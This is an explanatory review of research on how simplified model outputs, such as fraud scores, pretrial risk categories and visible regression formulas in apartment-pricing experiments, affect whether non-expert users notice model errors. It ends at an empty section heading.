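# How simplified AI outputs affect whether non-expert users catch errors

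## What users see of a model, and what it means to catch an error

Banks and payment companies use statistical models to score card payments for fraud. Insurers do the same with claims and lenders with loan applications, and tax software turns a taxpayer's answers into a finished return. The people who act on these outputs usually see a number, a word such as "high risk", a few reasons or a completed form, rather than the model itself. Designers simplify outputs so that people with no training in machine learning can use them, but they may also remove the detail that would reveal an error. Adding detail doesn't always help, since a reader who has to work through forty lines may miss the one that shows the error.

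Researchers in human–computer interaction have studied this problem through experiments in which people judge cases with a model's help. They often call these participants non-experts, meaning people who do not know how the model works. Some non-experts know the subject matter very well, such as a fraud analyst who has reviewed thousands of payments. Others, such as most taxpayers, know neither tax law nor how the software works.

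### From a card payment to a word on a screen

Suppose someone buys a €900 laptop from an online shop, 40 seconds after buying a €15 cable there with the same card. Before a model can score the laptop payment, software has to turn it into features, the inputs the model uses. *Credit card fraud detection through parenclitic network analysis* (2017) lists some typical ones: the size of the payment, the seconds since the card's last payment, the card's average payment over the past month, the hour of the day, and whether the last payment went to the same shop. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud-detection rules, adds the number of payments on the card in the past hour.

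By this point, the data no longer includes the laptop and the cable themselves. A customer who came back for a second item and a thief who first tried a stolen card on something cheap can produce the same row of numbers. Faulty inputs are also hard to spot. The payment company Stripe explains in *Risk insights*, a help page for its fraud-screening product Radar, that the model lacks some of the data it needs when a shop does not pass on details such as the buyer's email, IP or delivery address. Someone who sees only the result cannot tell whether the payment was odd or the record was incomplete.

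The model then combines the features into a single score. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar uses hundreds of risk factors and returns a number from 0 to 99. Say the laptop scores 68. One extreme feature could produce that score, and so could a dozen mildly unusual ones, so a user can't detect an error in a single feature from the score alone. For a small subset of payments, Stripe also deliberately changes the model's score before reporting it, to measure how well its models perform.

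Score thresholds determine which payments software handles alone and which a person reviews. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a card-fraud operation with scores from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approved payments under 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejected those above 617 (3.2%), leaving about 15% for human analysts. A fraudulent payment with a score of 480 would be approved without any analyst seeing it, so no improvement to the analysts' screen could help catch it. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes five layers of control, with people working only in the last.

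A single score also leaves out the base rate, the share of all payments that are fraudulent. Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at about 1 payment in 1,000, and the share of legitimate payments that Radar wrongly blocks at 0.1%. At those rates, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 wrongful blocks. Even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate, and a shop owner could not tell this from looking at one blocked order.

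Next, the score becomes a risk category. By default, Radar labels payments scoring 65 to 74 "elevated" risk and those scoring 75 or more "high" risk, so the laptop's 68 becomes "elevated". Payments scoring 75 and 99 are both labeled "high", although 75 is only one point above "elevated", so a reader who sees only the label cannot tell a borderline case from an extreme one. Stripe provides the score only on certain plans, so some shops see only the label. The ranges also change when Stripe rates business accounts instead of payments. For accounts, "elevated" covers scores from 50 to 89, according to Stripe's *Account fraud prevention*, so an 80 means high risk for a payment but elevated risk for an account.

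Giving reasons for a score can restore some of the lost information. Beside each payment, Stripe shows a selection of risk factors, such as whether the cardholder's name matches the email address, and a button to see more. Many systems generate reasons by feature attribution, which lists how much each feature pushed the score up or down. Suppose the average payment scores 20. The attribution for the laptop might add 28 points because the last payment was 40 seconds earlier, add 25 because the amount is 15 times the card's monthly average, and subtract 5 because the delivery address has been used before, for a total of 68. If the screen has room for only the two largest items, the reader won't see the one in the customer's favour.

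Some models are simple enough for a person to read such contributions directly. For others, developers use a separate method to produce an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe two such methods in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*. LIME fits a simple linear model that imitates the complex one near a single case. SHAP divides credit for the score among the features using Shapley values, a tool from game theory that averages the difference a feature makes over all the orders in which the features could be added. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach caution that post-hoc explanations may not reflect how the model really behaves, and that some methods give dissimilar explanations for similar cases. Even with better methods, an attribution would still describe only the model, so the +28 is accurate about the model whether the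 buyer was a thief or a forgetful customer.

In the last step, Radar acts on the payment. By default it blocks high-risk payments and allows elevated-risk ones, though on some plans it holds the elevated-risk ones for manual review. When a payment is blocked, the shop sees the message "Stripe blocked this charge as too risky." The block depends on the threshold as much as on the score, and the threshold is also becoming less visible. Stripe's *Radar risk settings* describes a change in which users choose a goal, such as "Maximize protection" or "Maximize revenue", and the software manages the block threshold for them. A shop that sees only the block cannot tell whether the model scored the payment badly or the setting was too strict.

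### Who can check an output against the case

A fraud analyst has evidence besides the model's score. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes specialists who consult internal and external records and may contact the account owner about a payment. An analyst who doubts the laptop's score can call the cardholder, whose answer does not depend on the model. Stripe lets reviewers look up other payments to the same business from the same card or IP address, which can expose a thief using many stolen cards from one connection.

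Kim, Maathuis and colleagues, in *Identifying XAI User Needs*, found the same habit of looking elsewhere when they interviewed staff connected with two financial AI systems, one for business loans and one for insurance fraud. The insurance system gives claim handlers a risk score and the five factors that contributed most to it. Interviewees treated the output as a starting point to combine with other knowledge of the case, and some said the list of factors left out how the suspected fraud would have worked. The interviewees for the insurance system were developers and consultants, so this is second-hand evidence of what claim handlers need.

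A taxpayer is usually worse placed to catch an error. Suppose tax software fails to apply a credit and shows a refund of $640 instead of $1,140. The taxpayer knows her salary and how many children she has, but she does not know that the credit exists and has no other figure to compare with the refund. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) makes a similar distinction. It studies a program that rates the mood of a person's writing because writers know how they feel and can check the rating against that, whereas ordinary users may be less able to interpret a medical diagnosis from an algorithm.

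The analyst's advantage over the taxpayer depends on their circumstances. An analyst who has ten seconds per payment and no time to call anyone is not much better able to catch an error than the taxpayer. A taxpayer who has last year's return at hand can at least notice that the refund has halved.

### Counting the errors that people catch

An output can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or override it. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) base their analysis on these four combinations. The table shows them for an invented set of 100 yes-or-no cases, with a model that is right in 90.

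| | Person follows | Person overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 81 (correct decision) | 9 (new error) | 90 |
| Model wrong | 6 (error passes) | 4 (error caught) | 10 |

The error-detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person rejects or corrects, which here is 4 of 10, or 40%. The false-override rate is the share of correct outputs that the person rejects, which here is 9 of 90, or 10%. Over-reliance means following a wrong output, as the person did in 6 cases.

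Adding the two kinds of correct decision gives 81 + 4 = 85. The model alone would have got 90. Yet the person did catch errors and showed some skill in doing so, since someone who overrode 13 outputs at random would on average have hit only 1.3 wrong ones. The trouble is that right outputs outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. Write *a* for the model's accuracy, *d* for the error-detection rate and *f* for the false-override rate:

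final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

The person improves on the model only if *d*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The detection rate must be more than nine times the false-override rate for a model that is right 90% of the time, and more than 99 times for one that is right 99% of the time. In the example, it is four times. This arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they seldom are. If letting an error through does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a mistaken override, the 4 errors caught outweigh the 9 mistaken overrides.

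How often people follow a model is, by itself, a poor measure of how well they catch its errors. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a model is right in two thirds of cases and people follow it in two thirds of cases. Their final accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which outputs they override.

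Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, provide a real counterpart to the table. They asked 240 people with some experience of used cars, none of them professional dealers, to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 supplied the advice, and the researchers chose listings on which it was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, which gives an error-detection rate of about 39% and a false-override rate of about 28%. They made the correct decision in 61.8% to 66.9% of trials, depending on what the screen showed, compared with the model's 75%.

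The barest screen showed only the model's verdict, while the fullest added separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, each with a written explanation. Final accuracy was highest with the fullest screen, but participants using it caught 35.4% of the wrong verdicts, against 43.8% with the barest. They agreed with the model more often whether it was right or wrong, and because it was usually right, this raised their accuracy. A study that reported only accuracy would have shown the fullest screen as a success and missed the lower rate of error detection. The evidence for that lower rate is mixed. A test across all four screens found no reliable difference, but the separate verdicts, analyzed on their own, lowered the rate from 41.9% to 35.8%, a statistically significant drop. The model was also wrong in a quarter of cases, which makes it unrepresentative of many deployed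 systems.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes describing this problem with terms from signal detection theory, a psychological account of how people pick out a signal under uncertainty. Sensitivity is how well someone can detect errors, and response bias is how readily they report an error on given evidence. A warning that makes users suspicious of everything will raise both the error-detection rate and the false-override rate, so both rates are needed to tell whether users have become better at spotting errors.

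Over-reliance rates from different studies should be compared with care, because researchers define over-reliance in more than one way. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users first decide alone, and over-reliance covers only cases in which they disagreed with a wrong output and then switched to it. One reason for this narrower definition is that, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer whether a person relied on a model when the two agreed from the start. But Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real settings do not include an independent human decision beforehand. Tax software, for example, does not ask people to work out their own refund first.

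### Why trust, satisfaction and understanding are different measures

Studies of explanations often ask participants whether they trust a system or find its explanations satisfying. The answers are useful to a company that wants to know whether its staff will use a tool. They do not show whether those staff would notice a mistake, because catching an error requires a judgement about one case and trust is an attitude towards the whole system. Schoeffer and colleagues add that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for following a model, since time pressure and self-confidence also affect what people do.

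In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for experiments that used people's behaviour to measure whether they relied on AI advice appropriately. They kept 22 studies from 729 search results, and 20 of the 22 used novices. Kim and colleagues found a similar imbalance in 73 user studies of explanations. Those studies measured 30 properties, including whether explanations were satisfying, compact and easy to use, but only two concerned performance.

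Understanding comes closer to error detection, but users who understand an output can still miss its errors. An analyst may be able to explain exactly where the laptop's +28 came from and still not know that the cardholder made both purchases. People can also be enthusiastic about explanations they do not follow. In Wortman Vaughan and Wallach's research, data scientists who used SHAP and another explanation tool often over-trusted the tools, and few could accurately describe in detail what the charts showed. For such reasons, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring objective performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust.

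### How much to show

Designers have sound reasons to hide detail. Stripe says Radar decides in less than 100 milliseconds, and no shop owner could read hundreds of factors for every order. Detail can also distract users. In the study by Springer and Whittaker, users expected a version of the mood program with word-by-word feedback to perform better, but changed their minds after trying it. Their comments suggest that the running feedback distracted them. The researchers conclude that people may benefit from simpler feedback at first, although they acknowledge that it hides possible errors.

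The case for showing detail starts with mistakes that people found only because they could see inside a model. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model consisted of readable rules, and the researchers noticed that one rule lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well, and the model had learned the effect of that treatment as if it were an effect of asthma. A doctor who saw only a risk score would have had little chance of discovering this.

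Detail also matters to people who want to contest a decision and to those who must justify one. US credit law requires lenders to explain credit decisions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people affected by automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Kim and colleagues observe that insurance staff also need reasons, because they have to tell customers why a claim failed.

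Much of the disagreement is about what a reader can do with a given detail. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's reliance on a model depended more on whether they could verify a claim independently than on whether they received an explanation. An analyst can check a delivery address by phoning the cardholder, and a taxpayer can look through the answers behind a tax calculation and see that one of her children is missing. Knowing how much weight the model gave either item gives them much less to check.

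## Risk categories in place of probabilities

Courts in the United States use risk assessment tools to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges deciding on bail or a sentence often get the estimate as a word instead of a probability. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a simple example, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment. A court officer answered yes-or-no questions about the defendant, mostly about criminal history. The answers gave a point total, with 0 to 5 meaning low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then phoned a judge, who heard the risk category but not the points and set bail within a few minutes.

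COMPAS is a commercial tool with hundreds of inputs. *Rank-based approach for estimating correlations in mixed ordinal data* (2018) describes its output as a decile of the predicted probability of rearrest and a label of low, medium or high. A decile is a rank, so someone in the ninth decile has a higher predicted risk than the lowest 80% of the comparison group, whatever the probability is. Researchers sometimes simplify the output further. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) groups deciles 1 to 4 as "low" and 5 to 10 as "high", so a defendant just below the middle of the ranking counts as high risk.

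### Who chooses the cut-offs

The designers of a tool decide how many categories it has and where each one starts. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020), a review of how such choices affect individual defendants, concludes that they are seldom based on legal or theoretical reasons. Budgets matter more. A tool for assigning probation supervision would be useless if it rated 90% of people as high risk, and agencies often adjust the predictions afterwards until the spread of risk matches what they expected or wanted. A "high" rating may therefore partly reflect how many people an agency can afford to supervise closely.

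Cut-offs can also reflect a policy. In June 2011, after the number of people behind bars had grown for years, a new Kentucky law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. About 90% of cases fell into those two categories, but judges had been granting such releases in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' earlier practice would have recommended release for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

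A tool can label a group "high risk" even when the outcome it predicts is rare. Greene and colleagues mention a pretrial tool for which only 4.9% of defendants failed to appear in court. Suppose such a tool ranks 10,000 defendants, of whom 490 will miss their date, and labels the top 1,000 "high risk". If people in that group miss court at three times the average rate, 147 of them miss it and 853 turn up. Even with a perfect ranking, 510 people in the group would turn up, because only 490 of all the defendants miss court. The label is accurate as a ranking, but a judge who takes "high risk" to mean "more likely than not to miss court" is mistaken and can't tell this from the label.

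Tools from different designers can also give the same person different labels. In the Iowa case *State v. Gordon*, a three-category tool called SOTIPS rated the defendant at high risk of another sexual offence, while the five-category STATIC-99R rated him average. Both tools may have worked as intended. The conflict gave the court a reason to examine what the labels were based on, which a single report would not have done.

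### How many errors a category hides

Suppose a model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and its designers divide them into three equal risk categories, with cut-offs at 0.333 and 0.667. A faulty input then raises every score by 0.1, up to a maximum of 1. The category changes only for people whose correct score was within 0.1 below a cut-off (0.233 to 0.333 or 0.567 to 0.667), who make up 20% of cases. In the other 80%, the judge sees the same category the correct score would have given, so even a very careful judge could not detect the error from it.

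More bands reveal more errors. With *k* equal bands and an upward error *e* no larger than one band, the share of cases that change category is

(*k* − 1)*e*

An error of 0.1 in the probability would change a person's band in 10% of cases if there were two bands, and in 90% if there were ten. On a scale from 1 to 20, like the one some child-protection workers see, it would change the band in 95% of cases, because only people already in the top band would stay where they were.

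In 80% of cases the error doesn't change the category, so the judge will make the same decision. But those cases are also evidence that the tool has a fault. An official who saw the numbers might notice that they had all risen since last month, while one who saw only the categories would see a change in just a fifth of cases. The immediate harm falls on the other 20%, whom a modest error moves into a higher category. To catch the error, their judges would have to know the case well enough to doubt the category. A smaller error of 0.01 changes the category in only 2% of cases, but it is enough to move a person at 0.66 from medium risk to high.

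Real scores are rarely spread so evenly, but the Kentucky tool had the same weakness. An officer could overcount by seven points, turning a 6 into a 13, and the judge would still hear "moderate". Overcounting a 13 by one point, however, would change the level to "high". The court data also recorded the levels but not the totals, so Albright had to reconstruct the totals from their components, as would anyone checking for miscounts.

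Categories are also hard to combine. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, criticizes the grids that engineers use to rate hazards and points out that ordered categories allow comparisons such as "higher than" but not sums or ratios. In one example, a US military standard would rate a weekly leak of 10 pounds of fuel above a leak of one ounce five times an hour, even though the second leak loses 52.5 pounds a week. A judge faces a similar problem when a tool reports a medium risk of reoffending, a low risk of missing court and a high risk of violence, because the words do not show how much larger one risk is than another.

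### What people take a risk word to mean

People also disagree about how likely a "likely" event is. In an early survey, the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent found that 23 intelligence officers attached different probabilities to expressions common in their own reports. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison, 2022) describes a larger experiment with 250 people, 50 native speakers each of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin. Participants coloured in a grid of 100 tiles to match each of 18 expressions, and also chose expressions to describe finished grids. They used similar words for chances above 80%, but their choices varied more in the middle and lower parts of the scale. For a grid showing a 40% chance, Arabic speakers used 15 of the 18 expressions and Mandarin speakers used seven.

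In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) tested whether this ambiguity affects decisions. They gave 200 people in the UK five lottery tickets each, one at a time, each with a possible prize of 200 pence. For 149 participants, a phrase from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports described the chance of winning, and the other 51 saw a percentage. Everyone then named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. A random offer decided whether it was sold, so participants had no reason to misstate what it was worth to them. Afterwards, the people who had read phrases translated them into percentages.

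| Phrase (percentage shown to the other group) | Average translation | Standard deviation, in points | Lowest and highest | Average price with words | Average price with numbers | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely (1%) | 10% | 17 | 0–95% | 76p | 75p | 2p |
| Unlikely (25%) | 27% | 12 | 0–80% | 89p | 98p | 50p |
| About as likely as not (50%) | 47% | 12 | 2–100% | 109p | 120p | 100p |
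| Likely (75%) | 69% | 11 | 25–100% | 140p | 154p | 150p |
| Virtually certain (99%) | 92% | 12 | 20–100% | 163p | 173p | 198p |

The average translations were fairly close to the intended values, but individual ones varied enormously. Describing the odds in words also seemed to lower the price of the more promising tickets, although these raw differences were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers then limited the comparison to people who had translated a phrase roughly as intended, and matched them with people of similar age and gender who had seen the number. People valued the "likely" ticket at 23 pence less than the 75% ticket, and the "about as likely as not" ticket at 14 pence less than the 50% ticket, and both differences were significant. Even a reader who guesses the right number can't be sure of it, and Bodenberger and Thommes attribute the differences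 to ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones.

The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Matching left only 61 of the 149 participants in the comparison for "likely", and the other three phrases had no reliable effect. People who saw numbers could also misprice tickets, asking an average of 75 pence for one worth 2 pence. At 50%, words brought the average price closer to the expected winnings. The tickets offered a prize, whereas a judge who hears "high risk" is worried about harm, so the direction of the effect may not carry over to courts.

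### Judges on either side of a boundary

Researchers can use court records to study how judges respond to risk labels in real decisions. In Kentucky, a defendant with 5 points was labeled "low" risk and one with 6 points "moderate". If bail decisions differ between these two scores by more than the trend across nearby scores would predict, judges are probably responding to the label. Albright applied this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013.

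The clearest evidence of the label's own effect comes from the boundary between low and moderate risk, because the 2011 law recommended release without money bail for both levels. After the law took effect, defendants just inside "low" were 9.9 percentage points more likely to get such a release than those just inside "moderate". If officers wrongly added one point to the risk scores of 100 defendants who should have scored 5, about ten more of them would face money bail or detention. Before the law, when officers did not have to mention the risk level, the gap was 7.9 percentage points. Albright infers from the two gaps that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases.

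Judges treated defendants in the moderate range much alike, whether they had 6 points or 13. They may have been responding to the word "moderate", but Albright suggests another explanation. A defendant with almost no criminal record is easy to recognize on a short phone call, while several risk factors take longer to discuss and make cases harder to tell apart.

At the boundary between moderate and high, the gap in release without money bail was 12.7 percentage points after the law, which is large given that only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 were released this way. Defendants on the high side differed in more than the word used for their risk. They got no recommendation for release, and about 60% of them had a previous felony conviction, compared with about 40% on the moderate side. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright subtracted the gap from before the law, 6.5 points,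 which reflected the word and the convictions but not the recommendation. After a correction for judges who had not been using the levels, the recommendation accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points, a 30% to 40% increase in release without money bail. The effect of the word "high" could be from zero to 8.1 points. The data from before the law cover less than three months, so these estimates are less certain than the number of cases suggests.

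Recommendations affected decisions even when the risk category gave judges no new information. After the law took effect, releases without money bail rose from 66% to about 81% among misdemeanour defendants with no risk factors, whom judges already knew to be low risk. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant committed a crime. Fear of blame could also make judges stricter. In Milwaukee, after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail decision had not followed the risk assessment. A judge may therefore act on a "high" label even while suspecting that it is wrong.

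Bo Cowgill's *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (2018) is an earlier study of this kind, and Albright cites it as evidence that abrupt changes in risk labels affect criminal proceedings. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* also draws on Cowgill, noting that judges sometimes use COMPAS scores for bail decisions and that longer bail time itself affects whether defendants reoffend. A label can therefore change the outcome it was meant to predict, which makes it harder to tell later whether the label was wrong.

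For the same reason, neither the Kentucky gaps nor Cowgill's result can be turned into an error-detection rate. Judges also get one-sided feedback. They may learn that a "low" rating was mistaken when a defendant disappears. But the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* points out that nobody finds out whether a defendant held in jail would have appeared for trial, so judges may never learn that a "high" rating was mistaken.

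### The case for categories

Greene and colleagues accept that judges might interpret raw probabilities differently, and that a shared set of categories could make their decisions more consistent. But they illustrate this with a survey in which federal judges in New York attached different probabilities to legal standards such as "preponderance of the evidence", which shows disagreement about words rather than numbers. In the lottery experiment, too, prices varied more for "likely" than for 75%, although the participants had not been taught what the phrases meant, and court staff could be.

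There is better evidence that judges' discretion causes problems. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. This supports getting many judges to follow a tool more often, but it does not show that the tool should report risk in words rather than probabilities. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that adopting a risk score increased release on non-financial bond, but they did not compare different ways of presenting the tool's results.

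Risk categories are plausibly faster to use than probabilities, which would help a judge who has a few minutes on the phone. Krisper, who would rather abandon risk matrices altogether, agrees that people find coarse scales more comfortable to use. But neither Albright nor Bodenberger and Thommes tested whether people decide faster with words. The lottery study recorded response times but used them only to adjust for participants' attentiveness.

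The third argument is that numbers look more exact than they are. A score of 0.62 may seem meaningfully different from 0.64 even when the model cannot reliably separate the two. Greene and colleagues explain that each extra feature narrows the group of similar people behind an estimate, which makes the estimate more uncertain. Rakotondravony and colleagues cite research in which numbers gave a false sense of precision. This argument therefore has some support, but risk tools generally do not report how uncertain their categories are either. Bodenberger and Thommes also cite studies suggesting that forecasters prefer words partly because vagueness helps them keep their credibility when a forecast turns out wrong.

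Greene and colleagues report little evidence overall that risk categories lead to better-informed decisions. A tool could keep the category word and add a number. Bodenberger and Thommes describe experiments by Budescu and colleagues in which readers came closer to the intended meaning of a phrase when a numerical range accompanied it. In the earlier court example, the officer could tell the judge that the defendant is high risk and that about 15 in 100 people in that group miss a court date. This would correct a judge who thought that "high" meant more than half. The judge would still need to hear the answers behind the total to catch a miscounted point.

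## The apartment-price experiments: a visible model and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants estimated what New York apartments had sold for. Nearly everyone had a model's help, but only some could see its formula. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the formula corrected a large error by the model less than people who didn't, although the researchers had expected the formula to help.

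### How the model priced an apartment

The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The researchers fitted it to apartments sold on Manhattan's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015. The simpler of its two versions used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explained it to participants as follows:

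predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The more complex version kept these numbers and added weights for six features: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Both versions accounted for 82% of the variation in prices. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, and both versions gave the same rounded figure for all but one apartment. Differences in how people behaved therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

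| Apartment | Bedrooms | Bathrooms | Square feet | Two-feature model's price | Sold for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary one | 1 | 1 | 925 | $1,015,000 | $925,000 |
| Apartment 11 | 1 | 2 | 750 | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| Apartment 12 | 1 | 3 | 726 | $1,516,000 | (invented) |
| Added in the fourth experiment | 1 | 3 | 350 | $1,140,000 | (invented) |

For the ordinary apartment, the bathroom adds $350,000 and the floor area $925,000. Subtracting $260,000 leaves $1,015,000, about 10% more than the buyer paid. In apartment 12, three bathrooms add $1,050,000 and the floor area $726,000, which comes to $1,516,000 after the same subtraction. With one bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000. The model also prices the 350-square-foot apartment above the ordinary one, which is more than two and a half times as large.

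These errors arise because the formula gives every bathroom the same value, whatever else is in the apartment. Among the 20 ordinary apartments in the first experiment, every one with two bathrooms had at least two bedrooms, so participants had seen nothing like apartment 12. To correct the model's price, they had to notice that three bathrooms are odd in a one-bedroom apartment, realize that the extra ones add little value, and name a lower figure. Everyone could see the bedroom and bathroom counts, because the screen listed all eight features even when the model used only two. Participants who could also see the formula could work out that bathrooms accounted for more than a million dollars of the model's price.

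### What the participants did

The first experiment randomly divided 1,250 participants into five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model with either two or eight features and either visible or hidden weights. The fifth had no model.

Participants first practised on ten apartments. For each, they saw the model's price, gave their own estimate and then learned the actual price. The test used twelve new apartments and gave no feedback. For each, participants looked at the apartment's features and guessed what the model would predict. They then saw its prediction, rated their confidence in it and gave their own estimate of the sale price. Apartments 11 and 12 always came last, so that a glaring mistake would not put people off the model early in the test.

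The researchers measured how well participants could predict the model by comparing their guesses of its price with its actual price. For ordinary apartments, they measured how closely participants followed the model by comparing its price with participants' own estimates. For the two unusual apartments, they made the same comparison but treated a large gap as a successful correction. These measures do not give an error-detection rate, because participants named a price instead of accepting or rejecting the model's.

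The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere in the United States.

### Predicting, following and correcting the model

In both experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula were by far the best at predicting the model's prices, which is unsurprising because they could calculate the prices themselves. In the first experiment, their guesses were on average $129,000 closer to the model's price than those of the worst group.

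Being able to predict the model did not make participants follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference between people who saw the two-feature formula and people who had the hidden eight-feature model. Participants with a model were more accurate than those without one, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied its price. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect this. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

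The researchers describe following the model on ordinary apartments as beneficial, which is true on average. But the model was often far off. Figures in the paper's appendix imply that the two-feature version missed the prices of the ten ordinary test apartments by about $178,000 on average. The experiments therefore compare a model that was usually better than the participants with one that was absurdly wrong, and provide little evidence about how people treat a model that is nearly always right.

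On apartment 12, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who did not, and the difference was significant in both experiments. The two-feature formula showed exactly how the model had valued three bathrooms, but people who saw it took almost nothing off the price on average. Their mean estimate was $1.48 million against the model's $1.5 million in the first experiment, and $146,000 against $150,000 in the second.

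Apartment 11 gave a less consistent result. Its two bathrooms made it less unusual, and the distance between people's estimates and the model's price did not differ significantly between visible and hidden models. In both experiments, however, people who saw a formula gave estimates further from the actual sale price than people who didn't. The two measures can give different results because an estimate above the model's price counts as a departure from the model, even though it is further from the sale price. Participants with no model did best on this apartment.

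### When the model was both visible and complex

People who saw all eight weights had the most information but did worst on ordinary apartments. The table compares them with the other three groups that had a model. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ.

| Eight visible weights, compared with the other model groups | First experiment | Second experiment |
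|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's price | Worse (p < 0.001) | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments | Less closely (p = 0.018) | Less closely (p = 0.012) |
| Accuracy of their own estimates | Worse (p = 0.007) | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| Largest gap in accuracy between any two model groups | About $16,000, or 1% of the average price | About $4,000, or 3% of the average price |

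People who saw eight weights were worse at predicting the model's output than people who saw none. The difference was small, and the researchers warn that with so many participants, a statistically significant difference may not matter in practice. They also made these comparisons after seeing the results, which makes them weaker evidence than the preregistered tests.

### Estimating the price before seeing the model

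In the third experiment, 999 participants priced all twelve test apartments before they heard of any model. They then went through the apartments again, this time with their first estimate and the model's price in view, and could revise the estimate. The researchers used this to calculate the weight of advice, a standard measure of how far someone moves towards a recommendation:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's price − first estimate|

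Someone who first priced apartment 12 at $900,000, saw the model's $1.5 million and settled on $1.2 million would have moved halfway to the model's price, for a weight of 0.5. Again, people who saw the short formula did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the model from those given the hidden eight-feature version. Attributing the hidden model's prices to a "Human Expert" made no significant difference either.

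This time, people who saw a formula corrected the errors about as well as those who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, people who had to price an apartment unaided would have looked at its features more carefully and might have noticed the bathrooms. Second, they had a different number in front of them when they gave their final answer. In the first two experiments, that number was the participant's guess of the model's price, which can act as an anchor, a figure that pulls later estimates towards it. People who knew the formula guessed accurately and so had a high anchor. Those without it wrongly assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, guessed too low, and may have given better final estimates as a result.

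### A warning about unusual apartments

The researchers designed the fourth experiment to separate these two reasons. They removed the step in which people guessed the model's price, which also removed the different anchors. They used only the two-feature model, visible to about half of the 800 participants and hidden from the rest. For the unusual apartments, half of each group also saw a red message that pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. After pricing five ordinary apartments, everyone priced apartment 12 and the 350-square-foot apartment in random order, with an ordinary one between them.

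Without the message, people who saw the formula made smaller corrections for both unusual apartments than people who did not, as before (p < 0.001 for each). The message led to larger corrections overall, and among people who saw it, the difference between the visible and hidden models was no longer significant (p = 0.996 for apartment 12 and p = 0.10 for the smaller one). Both groups that saw the message gave lower average prices than either group that did not.

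Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that a visible formula seems to cause information overload, meaning that the extra numbers on the screen draw attention away from the apartment's features, so people fail to notice the third bathroom. If so, the message would work by directing their attention back to it.

### Was it too much detail?

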